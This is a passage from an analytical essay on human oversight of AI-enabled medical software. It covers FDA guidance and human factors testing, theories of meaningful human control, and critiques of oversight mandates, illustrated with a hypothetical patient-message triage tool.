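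The 67-page draft covers a device's whole life, including its user interface and risk management, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists transparency among the draft's main themes. The FDA encourages makers to write clear labelling, including instructions for use, that explains what the AI does and what its limits are. It also recommends that they submit evidence of the device's performance and their risk management plans.

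Such labelling, like the instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act requires, could help the nurse detect errors by warning her which messages to read herself. But it can describe only the weaknesses that the maker has found, and it helps only if she sees it. The same warning will probably help more beside the label on her screen than deep in a manual, which is one reason the user interface matters for oversight.

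Performance studies provide evidence about oversight only if clinicians take part. Suppose the triage tool correctly flags 80 of 100 emergencies. If nurses catch 10 of the other 20, the nurses and the tool together catch 90. With a worse display, nurses might catch only 2 and wrongly downgrade 5 that the tool had flagged, for a total of 77. A study of the software alone would give 80 in both cases. A study of nurses using the tool would reveal the difference, but closer analysis would be needed to tell whether the nurses had missed the errors or had noticed them and failed to act.

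### How the human factors guidance models a user

Human factors engineering applies knowledge about people's abilities and limits to the design of equipment. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends how device makers should use it. The agency revised the document in August 2026, mostly to update its definitions and move advice on what to submit into a separate guidance. The consultancy Emergo by UL found in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the core expectations, including those on critical tasks and validation testing, had not changed.

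In the 2016 edition, the FDA models device use as a loop. The user perceives information from the device, interprets it, decides what to do, and then uses the controls, for example to change a setting or stop the device. The device responds, and the user may take its feedback into account and repeat the loop. Each step can fail separately. An alarm may be hard to hear, a number may be easy to misread, or a button may be impossible to reach in time.

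This is close to the distinction between detection, explanation and correction, but the steps don't match exactly. Perceiving means taking in what the device shows. A nurse who reads the word "routine" has perceived the output, but she hasn't detected the error until she compares the label with the message. Interpreting is nearer to point (c) of Article 14(4) than to explanation in the full sense. Acting corresponds well to output correction. The loop doesn't include system correction, which other FDA rules cover, such as those on recalls.

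In its worked example, the FDA divides the use of a hand-held blood glucose meter into seven tasks, which begin with inserting a test strip and end with reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do. None of the tasks is to consider whether the value is wrong. Omitting that step may be a fair simplification for a meter, but omitting it for the triage tool would leave out most of the nurse's job if the company is counting on her to catch the tool's mistakes.

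Much therefore depends on which tasks a maker lists, especially which *critical tasks*. The FDA defines a critical task as one that would or could cause serious harm if the user performed it incorrectly or not at all, where harm includes compromised medical care. The agency bases this classification on how severe the harm could be rather than how likely it is, because it considers the probability of use errors very hard to determine. Moving an emergency out of the routine queue clearly meets this definition, since a patient could die if the nurse doesn't do it.

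But the company must first recognise checking the labels as a task. It might describe the nurse's job as working through the queue in order, and list only opening messages and answering them. The 2016 definition of *use error* allows this. It covers an action or omission that differs from what the manufacturer expected, and excludes results caused by device failure alone. If the company expected the nurse to check the labels, her failure to notice a wrong one can be a use error. If it expected her to follow them, she did what it expected, and the error is the software's.

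### What validation testing involves

Near the end of development, the maker tests whether the intended users can operate the finished device without serious errors. For this *human factors validation testing*, the FDA recommends that participants represent the real users and perform every critical task, using the final interface under conditions realistic enough to reflect actual use. The tests usually simulate use, although some devices need to be tested in actual use.

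The general minimum is 15 participants, or 15 from each group of users whose characteristics or tasks differ in ways that matter. If both nurses and receptionists used the triage tool, the company would need at least 30. The company's employees should not take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users. Participants should get the same training as real users, followed by a gap before the test so that they forget some of it. They must not think aloud during the test, because people don't normally work that way.

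The maker defines success for each task beforehand and has observers record what the participants do, including "close calls", in which a user makes a potentially harmful mistake but recovers in time. The maker uses questions to test knowledge that behaviour doesn't show, such as whether a user understands a warning. Afterwards an interviewer asks each participant about every error and difficulty, including errors the participant didn't notice.

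These interviews could separate the abilities quite well. Suppose three nurses leave the Tylenol message in the routine queue. One never read past the first line. Another thought the message looked urgent but assumed the tool had information she lacked. The third tried to move it but couldn't find the button. All three would have failed the same task, but the company would need a different remedy for each.

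The FDA also sets strict limits on how a device maker may respond to bad results, and these are more specific than anything in Article 14. A maker can't answer serious errors by promising better instructions or more training unless it supplies data showing that these work. It also can't leave a fixable design flaw for the next version. If serious errors persist, it must show that it can't practically reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

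One weakness of the method as a test of oversight is that none of its four conditions requires a scenario in which the software is wrong. A company could test whether nurses can open, read and re-rank correctly labeled messages and learn nothing about whether they catch errors. To test that, it would have to include *seeded errors*, which are known errors that testers place among the outputs. The FDA does want makers to consider rare scenarios that could cause serious harm, and a wrong label on an emergency would be a good candidate.

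The other weakness is that 15 participants are too few to measure how often nurses catch errors, though they are enough to expose many design faults. If a button confuses one nurse in five, the chance that it will confuse at least one of 15 is 1 − 0.8<sup>15</sup>, or about 96%. But suppose that each of the 15 sees one mislabelled emergency and catches it. If nurses in general missed 18% of such messages, a result this good would still occur about 5% of the time (0.82<sup>15</sup>), so the test could not rule out a miss rate of nearly one in five. The FDA asks makers to analyse the results qualitatively, which is sensible for finding design faults.

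### Which AI products the tests reach

Decision support software that meets all four of the Cures Act's criteria isn't a medical device, so human factors guidance doesn't apply to it. The guidance is also unlikely to have much effect on the single-recommendation software that the FDA has chosen not to regulate. Clinicians' judgement is therefore least likely to be tested with the software that relies on it most explicitly.

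This is in tension with the FDA's advice to device makers. The agency considers design changes the most effective way to prevent use errors, and ranks written information and training last because users have to remember them or look them up. Yet a developer can meet much of the fourth criterion with information in the labelling. The two positions are consistent if exempt software is less dangerous, and the exclusion of medical images and urgent decisions suggests that it is. But a wrong recommendation can still do serious harm even when the decision isn't urgent.

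Not every device maker has to submit test results. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, FDA engineers Fiala and Maiorana (2026) describe how a separate final guidance sorts submissions into three categories. The agency published the guidance in May 2026 and began to apply it on 1 August. Only submissions in the third category include validation data. A new device with critical tasks falls into that category if factors such as a complex interface, a history of use errors or inadequate risk controls make testing necessary.

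In one FDA example that matters for AI, a company changes the algorithm of software that finds lesions in the digestive tract, but leaves the interface, users, training and labelling unchanged. The change falls into the first category, so the company submits a short summary and no new human factors data. That makes sense if the question is whether doctors can still use the controls. But the new algorithm may miss different lesions than the old one did, so a doctor who had learned where the old version tended to fail might look in the wrong places.

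The company may still have to show that the new algorithm performs well, and it must follow binding rules on device design. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, notes that the FDA recommends keeping human factors information on file whether or not the maker submits it, and that inspectors might look at it more closely in future. In her firm's experience, reviewers expect to see human factors study results.

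Generative AI is another gap. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way, so a triage tool built on a language model would have no precedent if the FDA treated it as a device. In August 2026 the agency released a discussion paper on such devices, which proposes to rate their risk partly by how independently they act, from software that only informs to software that acts without supervision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the discussion paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy.

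### Required, assumed and binding

The table shows how each document addresses the abilities of clinicians who use the software. None calls for clinicians to correct the system itself.

| Document | Detection | Explanation | Output correction | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act, fourth criterion | Assumed | Required, but only for software that is to escape device regulation | Assumed | Binding statute |
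| 2026 decision support guidance | Assumed | Recommended in detail, mostly as background on the software | Assumed | Non-binding |
| 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices | Supported by labelling on the AI's limits | Supported in part by labelling on what the AI does | Largely assumed | Non-binding draft |
| Human factors guidance | Tested if the maker treats catching errors as a critical task | Only as far as interpreting what the device shows | Tested if it is a critical task | Non-binding |

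Binding regulations back the FDA's human factors guidance. When the FDA first issued the guidance, those regulations required device makers to address users' needs in the design and to validate the result, according to FDA staff Hoste, Feng and Wiyor in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. The Quality Management System Regulation has since replaced those rules, and according to Lenz it also requires makers to verify and validate their designs. A company that never checked whether people could use its product safely would risk breaking the regulation, even though the 15-participant figure is only a recommendation.

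The FDA can also make binding rules for one type of device at a time. On 30 November 2026 it published orders that place two kinds of analysis software in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, with "special controls" their makers must follow. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the controls for one kind, software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras, address risks including algorithm failure and false positives. The agency could use the same power to require evidence that clinicians catch errors made by a particular kind of software and correct them in time.

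## What scholars of meaningful human control require

Article 14 and the FDA's guidance leave open what makes a person's control over a machine real rather than nominal. Philosophers and engineers took up that question in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 (unrelated to the AI Act) made "meaningful human control" a condition for the acceptable use of such weapons, according to *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021). One fear was a *responsibility gap*, in which a weapon kills civilians but nobody had enough control over it to be fairly held responsible. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but it didn't specify what engineers should build.

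### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) supplied a theory that much later work builds on. They argue that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough for meaningful control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she may know too little to judge whether to press it.

In their theory of moral responsibility, the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza argue that people control their actions if the process that produces their decisions responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may lack this control because she sees a good reason to go outside and help an injured stranger but can't act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from individuals to systems of people, machines and institutions, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful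 human control.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the facts had been different in a way that mattered. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to recognise the snow. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

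For the patient-message tool, the relevant reason is that patients in danger need an answer quickly. The tool tracks this reason if it would mark a message as urgent when the patient is in danger, and not otherwise. A tool that lowers the priority of any message naming a painkiller is relying on an incidental feature, like the snow in the earlier example. It will still be right about most questions on Tylenol, so testing it on ordinary questions would not expose the fault.

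*Tracing* means that the system's conduct leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who meets two requirements. She must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and she must understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. There is a responsibility gap because no one person meets both requirements. The same could happen if the triage company's engineers knew that the tool did badly on pregnant patients, while the nurses who felt responsible for those patients believed it was reliable.

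The responsible person need not be the one at the controls when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. A clinic manager who locks the queue, knowing that the tool makes mistakes, may similarly be responsible for Tuesday's delay.

### When a nurse can see the error but cannot change the outcome

Because tracking applies to the tool and the people around it together, a nurse can make up for a tool that fails. If the tool responds to the word "Tylenol" in a message, a nurse who recognizes the signs of pre-eclampsia can override it and move the message. The clinic as a whole has then responded to the right reason.

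If the clinic has locked the queue, it is in the same position as the person with agoraphobia. Somebody in the organisation recognises a strong reason to act, but the organisation does not act on it, so tracking fails for this message even though somebody detected the error.

Her position under tracing is less clear. She understands the tool well enough to see that it has failed, and she knows that the patient's family may blame her, so she arguably meets both requirements as the definition states them. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing, besides identifying someone to blame after an accident, requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. On that fuller account, the nurse satisfies only the part of tracing that concerns understanding.

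Conversely, tracking can succeed while tracing fails. A retrained tool might sort messages almost perfectly in a clinic where nobody knows how far to trust it or feels answerable for it. Tracing would then fail unless someone at the company met its requirements.

Neither condition calls for an explanation of each output, since tracing requires only that someone understand the system's capabilities and effects.

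### Responsibility, authority and ability

Tracking and tracing are still rather abstract for someone who has to design a product. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, a Delft team that includes van den Hoven, translated tracking and tracing into four properties and worked through two examples: self-driving cars and software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

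One property is an explicit limit on the situations in which the system should operate, which may be fewer than those in which it can. The triage tool can sort messages from pregnant patients, but the clinic might decide it shouldn't. Another is that people and machines have compatible models of the task and of each other. If a driver thinks the car is in control but its software leaves control to her, nobody is driving. The clinic would have a similar problem if its nurses assumed the tool had checked each patient's record, while the company assumed the nurses would.

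The team also wants explicit links between a system's actions and human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to find the decisions that led to an outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did. In the clinic, this requirement would mean recording who locked the queue and why.

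The remaining property matters most for oversight. A person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Authority means the control that the person's role and the system's design allow her to exercise. Ability includes her skill, tools and time. The nurse with the locked queue has the ability to sort messages correctly but no authority over the sorting, so the clinic breaks the first inequality if it makes her responsible for it. A nurse with a working override and two hundred messages to clear before lunch has authority over all of them, but may have time to read only sixty properly. If so, her clinic breaks the second inequality. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

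There are two ways to repair either mismatch. In the first nurse's case, the clinic could give her the override or tell her that she is no longer responsible for the sorting. Both restore the inequality, but the second leaves the pregnant woman waiting. The rule about responsibility therefore protects overseers from unfair demands, but it protects patients only in combination with tracking, which fails as long as nobody can correct the label.

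### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, separate knowing from acting most sharply. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can take an action that would make a relevant difference. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or interventions that her employer routinely ignores. How much causal power the overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may require a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

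*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it, so it covers more than detection. If a nurse sees that a label is wrong but doesn't know that the software lets her change it, she has causal power but lacks epistemic access. An explanation of the output may help, but Sterz and colleagues treat it as one aid among several. An overseer doesn't need to understand every aspect of the system, as long as she knows enough to do her job.

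The other two conditions cover people who know what to do and could do it, but don't. *Self-control* means the overseer can choose any of the available actions and follow through. A severely sleep-deprived person may lack it, and so may an ordinary person whose job is so dull that her mind inevitably wanders. *Fitting intentions* means she wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions might have full knowledge and control but use them to overturn fair results.

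Intentions can also go wrong for more ordinary reasons. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may leave an output alone if they think they couldn't justify changing it. A nurse with a strong hunch and no time for paperwork might do the same. She might also hesitate if the clinic judges her on how quickly she clears the queue, since every override creates urgent work.

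*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) shows how working conditions can affect overseers' motivation. In four small workshops, people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of their role, more insight into how the AI reached its grades, and a sense that they were contributing something. Workshops this small can't establish how often overseers lose motivation, but they suggest that the way an employer designs the job can undermine overseers' self-control and good intentions.

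The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, according to Sterz and colleagues, who summarise their view in a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The nurse with the locked queue is therefore not morally responsible for the sorting, even if her job description makes her responsible for it, because she has no causal power over it. The racist admissions officer is fully responsible but still not an effective overseer. Article 14 has fairly close counterparts to the first three conditions, but Sterz and colleagues find little in it that corresponds to fitting intentions.

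### Finding the point at which oversight broke down

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions in their framework, which divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. They treat monitoring as a problem of *signal detection*, in which the overseer gathers clues until she has enough evidence to step in. The amount of evidence she requires affects both how often she misses an error and how often she intervenes needlessly. A nurse who moves messages to the urgent queue at the slightest doubt will miss fewer emergencies, but she will also fill the queue with harmless questions.

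Their three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention can help locate a failure. The table applies them to the message about Tylenol.

| Precondition | How oversight could fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The screen does not show that the patient is pregnant | Display key facts from her record |
| The overseer detects it | The visual symptoms come at the end of a long message, and the nurse stops reading too soon | Highlight symptoms in the text |
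| She interprets it correctly | The nurse takes the symptoms for an ordinary migraine | Train nurses in the warning signs of pre-eclampsia |
| She is capable of intervening | Only a supervisor may change the label | Give nurses that permission |
| The intervention is feasible | The nurse changes the label, but no clinician is free until the next day | Keep a clinician on call |

A study that recorded only whether the patient got help in time would count all five cases as the same failure. Gaube and colleagues separate knowing from acting less clearly than Sterz and colleagues do, because they include a correct understanding of the situation in the capability to intervene. They also judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, whereas Sterz and colleagues define it by what the overseer has and wants.

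Gaube and colleagues add a *compliance* layer above the real-time and systemic layers of oversight to enforce legal and contractual duties. In their radiology example, a radiologist overrides a wrong output for one patient and reports the pattern. A clinical lead can then suspend the tool for the affected conditions and inform the vendor. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to require retraining.

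These layers let an overseer pass on a problem she can't fix herself. If the nurse with the locked queue reports Tuesday's message, the clinic might stop using the tool for pregnant patients before Thursday.

Scholars disagree about how much of the work of correcting a system counts as human oversight. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer may adjust a system's parameters, but they treat engineering decisions as a separate task that the same person might also perform. Gaube and colleagues use a wider definition that includes redesign and retraining. If nurses catch the same error every week because a company never repairs its tool, the company has an oversight problem under the wider definition, but its oversight might be excellent under the narrower one.

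Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down each person's role revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests that the framework can expose gaps in a plan, but the exercise didn't test whether overseers who follow the completed plan catch more errors.

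### Approving every output or watching from outside

Some of these failures depend on what happens if the overseer does nothing. Baum and Laux use that question to distinguish a "gate" from a "switch". They call a gate's involvement in the decision *constitutive* and a switch's *corrective*.

An influential scale of automation places human approval and human veto one level apart. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the person's role in kind. For example, if a nurse who checks a tool's labels on messages steps away from her desk, the messages wait for her at level five, but the labels take effect without her at level six.

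Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer who doesn't have to approve each decision may protect people better than one who must approve them all but does so with little scrutiny. For example, a tool might label 200 patient messages and get 10 wrong. A nurse who has to approve every label clicks through them and catches one error. Another nurse doesn't have to approve any labels, but she knows which groups of patients the tool handles poorly. She reads 40 messages from those groups, which contain 6 of the errors, and catches 5.

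Comparing a good switch with a bad gate doesn't show that switches are better in general. A nurse who had time to read all 200 messages carefully might catch eight or nine errors. Removing the duty to approve can also make a person less attentive. Baum and Laux cite Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", which found that automation can leave people with a harder job and less practice at it. Their argument still undermines the idea that a signature on each decision is enough. EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a nominal approver might satisfy that wording without protecting anyone.

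Baum and Laux define human oversight as corrective. An overseer must be systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. This definition fits the AI Act imperfectly, since Article 14 requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. However, Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the Act's terms.

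Scholars also distinguish between intervening while a system runs, reviewing its record periodically, and setting limits on it beforehand. Only intervening while it runs can correct an individual output that has already gone wrong. Limits set in advance matter most when events move too fast for anyone to react. For example, a driver cannot override an emergency brake in time, but someone can adjust its sensitivity before the journey.

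One person may have both roles, like a nurse who answers messages and also watches for the tool's mistakes. Baum and Laux warn that this familiarity can make her lose the critical distance that oversight needs. Long use of a system can have a similar effect. In another example, an intensive care clinician has learned to see danger largely through a warning system's predictions. She can override the system, but she may have the same blind spots as it does. Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the software show overseers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

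### Whose control, and whose reasons

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that it can mean too many things. The person in control might be a designer, a nurse, a patient or a regulator, and she might control the training data, the outputs or the decision to use the system at all. The triage company could say that its tool is under human control because engineers chose its data, and the clinic could say so because nurses have an override. Both might be right, but about different kinds of control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer their four properties partly as an answer to critics who call the concept ill-defined and say that it ignores the context in which people work.

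Tracking is also ambiguous about which kind of reasons a system should respond to. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes the reasons that motivate people from *normative* reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Several writers on automated driving have said that a vehicle should respond to its driver's intentions and plans, which are at best motivating reasons. Tracking motivating reasons could be dangerous in a clinic. If a manager wanted a short urgent queue so that response times looked good, a tool that tracked this motive would keep emergencies out of the queue.

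Veluwenkamp concludes that systems should track normative reasons. The theories of responsibility behind meaningful human control support this conclusion. People with an addiction act on motives, but they lack control because they can't act on their good reasons to stop.

This creates a new difficulty if, as classical utilitarianism and some other moral theories hold, all moral reasons apply equally to everyone. The nurse, the supervisor and the engineer would then all have the same reason to help the pregnant woman, so we could not use tracking to identify which of them was responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine responsibility, and tracking only to assess whether the system responds to the right considerations. This seems clearly better for thinking about oversight, because whether someone corrected an error is a separate question from who should answer for it.

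In another reply, *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons and people on a scale by how closely they relate to the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to steer right is closer to what the car does than her plan to get home is. Veluwenkamp accepts the scale but applies it to normative reasons.

Even a perfect classification would leave cases where the reasons don't settle the answer, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that these cases threaten both tracking and tracing. Suppose the clinic has one appointment left today and must choose between a patient in severe pain and one with a painless lump that might be cancer. If neither choice is clearly better, the tool has no right answer to track, and an overseer who disagrees with it may not have detected an error.

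### Control without anyone intervening

Another objection is that a system can satisfy the tracking condition when nobody can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that it can. The people whose reasons matter may be designers or legislators rather than operators, and their control may be distant in space and time. Designers can also improve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes so that they never meet cyclists. Similarly, if a clinic used its tool only to sort requests for appointment reminders, nurses might have no outputs worth overriding.

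Meaningful human control has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and tracing requires people who understand the system and can prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the argument that commanders keep enough control over an autonomous weapon simply by following current targeting procedures before launch, because they may not understand the weapon well enough. But the person who prevents the harm could still be a designer who acted years earlier, so the theory, unlike Article 14, doesn't guarantee an overseer with an override.

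This is reasonable for an emergency brake, which no human could oversee in the moment. It makes little difference for the triage tool, since a tool that misses emergencies fails to track the relevant reason unless someone corrects its mistakes. The larger problem with basing safety law on the theory is that it permits deliberate harm. To gain an advantage, a commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control, because the weapon responds to his reasons and he is clearly to blame. Sterz and colleagues would count it as ineffective oversight, because his intentions don't fit the role.

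### How much is enough

None of these accounts includes a threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to reasons "sufficiently", and let the context determine what level is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues say their conditions are intentionally vague, and that how much effectiveness is enough is an important question but beyond their scope. Baum and Laux note that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

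The conditions for meaningful human control set no numerical thresholds, and the defence is that no single figure could suit both a robot arm and an admissions tool. That is a good reason to leave numbers out of a definition, but a regulator who must approve or reject a product has to get them from another source. The conditions can still settle extreme cases without numbers, because an overseer who cannot change an output lacks causal power under any threshold.

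Setting a separate threshold for each condition could also mislead. If oversight of a wrong label has a 90% chance of passing each of the five points in Gaube and colleagues' framework, given that it has passed the earlier ones, the chance that the nurse corrects the label in time is only 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%.

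## The case that oversight mandates assign blame without power

Few people deny that an attentive overseer with a working override is worth having. Sceptics complain that laws assign people this role without checking whether they can perform it, and that the organisations behind a bad system can then blame the overseer.

### Oversight as permission to use a bad system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably.

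An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve each one. Giving officials discretion to override an algorithm helps only if they use it well, and most of the research Green reviews suggests that people are bad at judging when to override. The documents that call for meaningful oversight say overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. Green replies that most officials in high-stakes settings can already disagree, that explanations may increase people's trust in wrong outputs, and that training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

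He also thinks the task is harder than it looks. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong. This argument is weakened by the fact that a person who does worse on average can still catch particular errors. A maternity nurse might be less accurate than the triage tool over a thousand ordinary messages and still recognise a case of pre-eclampsia that the tool misses.

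Green also objects that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion to address its concerns about the software's errors and due process. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. There is no reason to consult the score if it is not allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court still has to decide whether it is accurate enough.

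According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, oversight under the AI Act should also help build trust in AI and so encourage organisations to adopt it. That seems reasonable if overseers catch errors, but the promise of a human reviewer may reassure patients just as much if overseers miss them.

Green's main example of shifted blame is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green concedes that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

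### Green's proposal: show that oversight works before relying on it

Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that a government agency justify both the algorithm and the planned oversight in writing before adopting them. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however well they worked. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An agency could leave a routine decision mostly to a well-tested algorithm, but should not use a poor one for decisions that need individual judgement. In cases between these extremes, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

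The tests would start with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then move on to practitioners. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor overseers after adoption, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need similar approval from the city council before they can use surveillance technology.

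Green's proposal would presume oversight ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. If the clinic belonged to a public health service, it would have to show that nurses can catch the triage tool's mistakes, and that they make better decisions with the tool than without it. It could not rely on figures for the tool's accuracy instead.

A test before adoption may still overstate how well overseers will perform later. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that AI is taking over the work that keeps overseers in practice. A nurse who passes the test after years of sorting messages herself may do worse after three years of watching the tool sort them, so the monitoring would have to include retesting her.

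### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, an operator who barely controlled the system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as planned. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so more cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because a worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank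 that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but said the accident would have been minor without the human failures. Elish points out that managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and that designers had built a control room in which the operators could not see what was happening.

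Elish writes that the operators knew of the malfunction but lacked the information or authority to correct it. The case that they lacked information is much stronger than the case that they lacked authority. Elish suggests that the plant's management may have discouraged staff from raising safety concerns, but the operators were able to override an automatic safety system, and they did. They took the wrong action because they lacked a correct explanation of the problem they had detected, so more power would not have helped them.

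Operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients' reports of pain. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

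### A human in the loop, but for what?

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise lawmakers who respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person without deciding what that person should do. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A badly designed team may be as slow as a person and as inflexible as a machine, instead of having the strengths of both as such lists suggest.

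"Humans in the Loop" identifies nine roles for the human. She might correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or carry responsibility. She might also be there to show that somebody has done something about the risks, to slow the process down, to keep her job, or to help people use the system.

These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to understand how the machine reached them, but doesn't need to be able to change them. A "liability sponge", who takes the legal and moral blame, may need no power at all. The nurse with the locked queue can't correct the tool's errors, but she could still take the blame for them. A law that only requires a human to be involved would not distinguish between someone who can correct errors and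 a liability sponge.

Crootof and colleagues criticized the 2021 draft of the AI Act because it told providers to design systems for oversight and told users to follow the instructions, which left nobody responsible for the person and the machine as a whole. They feared that the draft's emphasis on the overseer's powers might overload her or set her up for blame. Article 26(2) of the final Act partly addresses this criticism by giving deployers duties of their own. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers courts that might make judges oversee the systems they use. A judge has the authority to reject a risk score, but that authority won't help her notice that the score is wrong.

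### Missing an error and being unable to correct it

Critics of oversight often conflate the claim that overseers fail to detect errors with the claim that they take the blame for errors they detect but can't correct. These claims correspond to the two ways of breaking Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule, which are giving overseers more authority than ability and more responsibility than authority, respectively.

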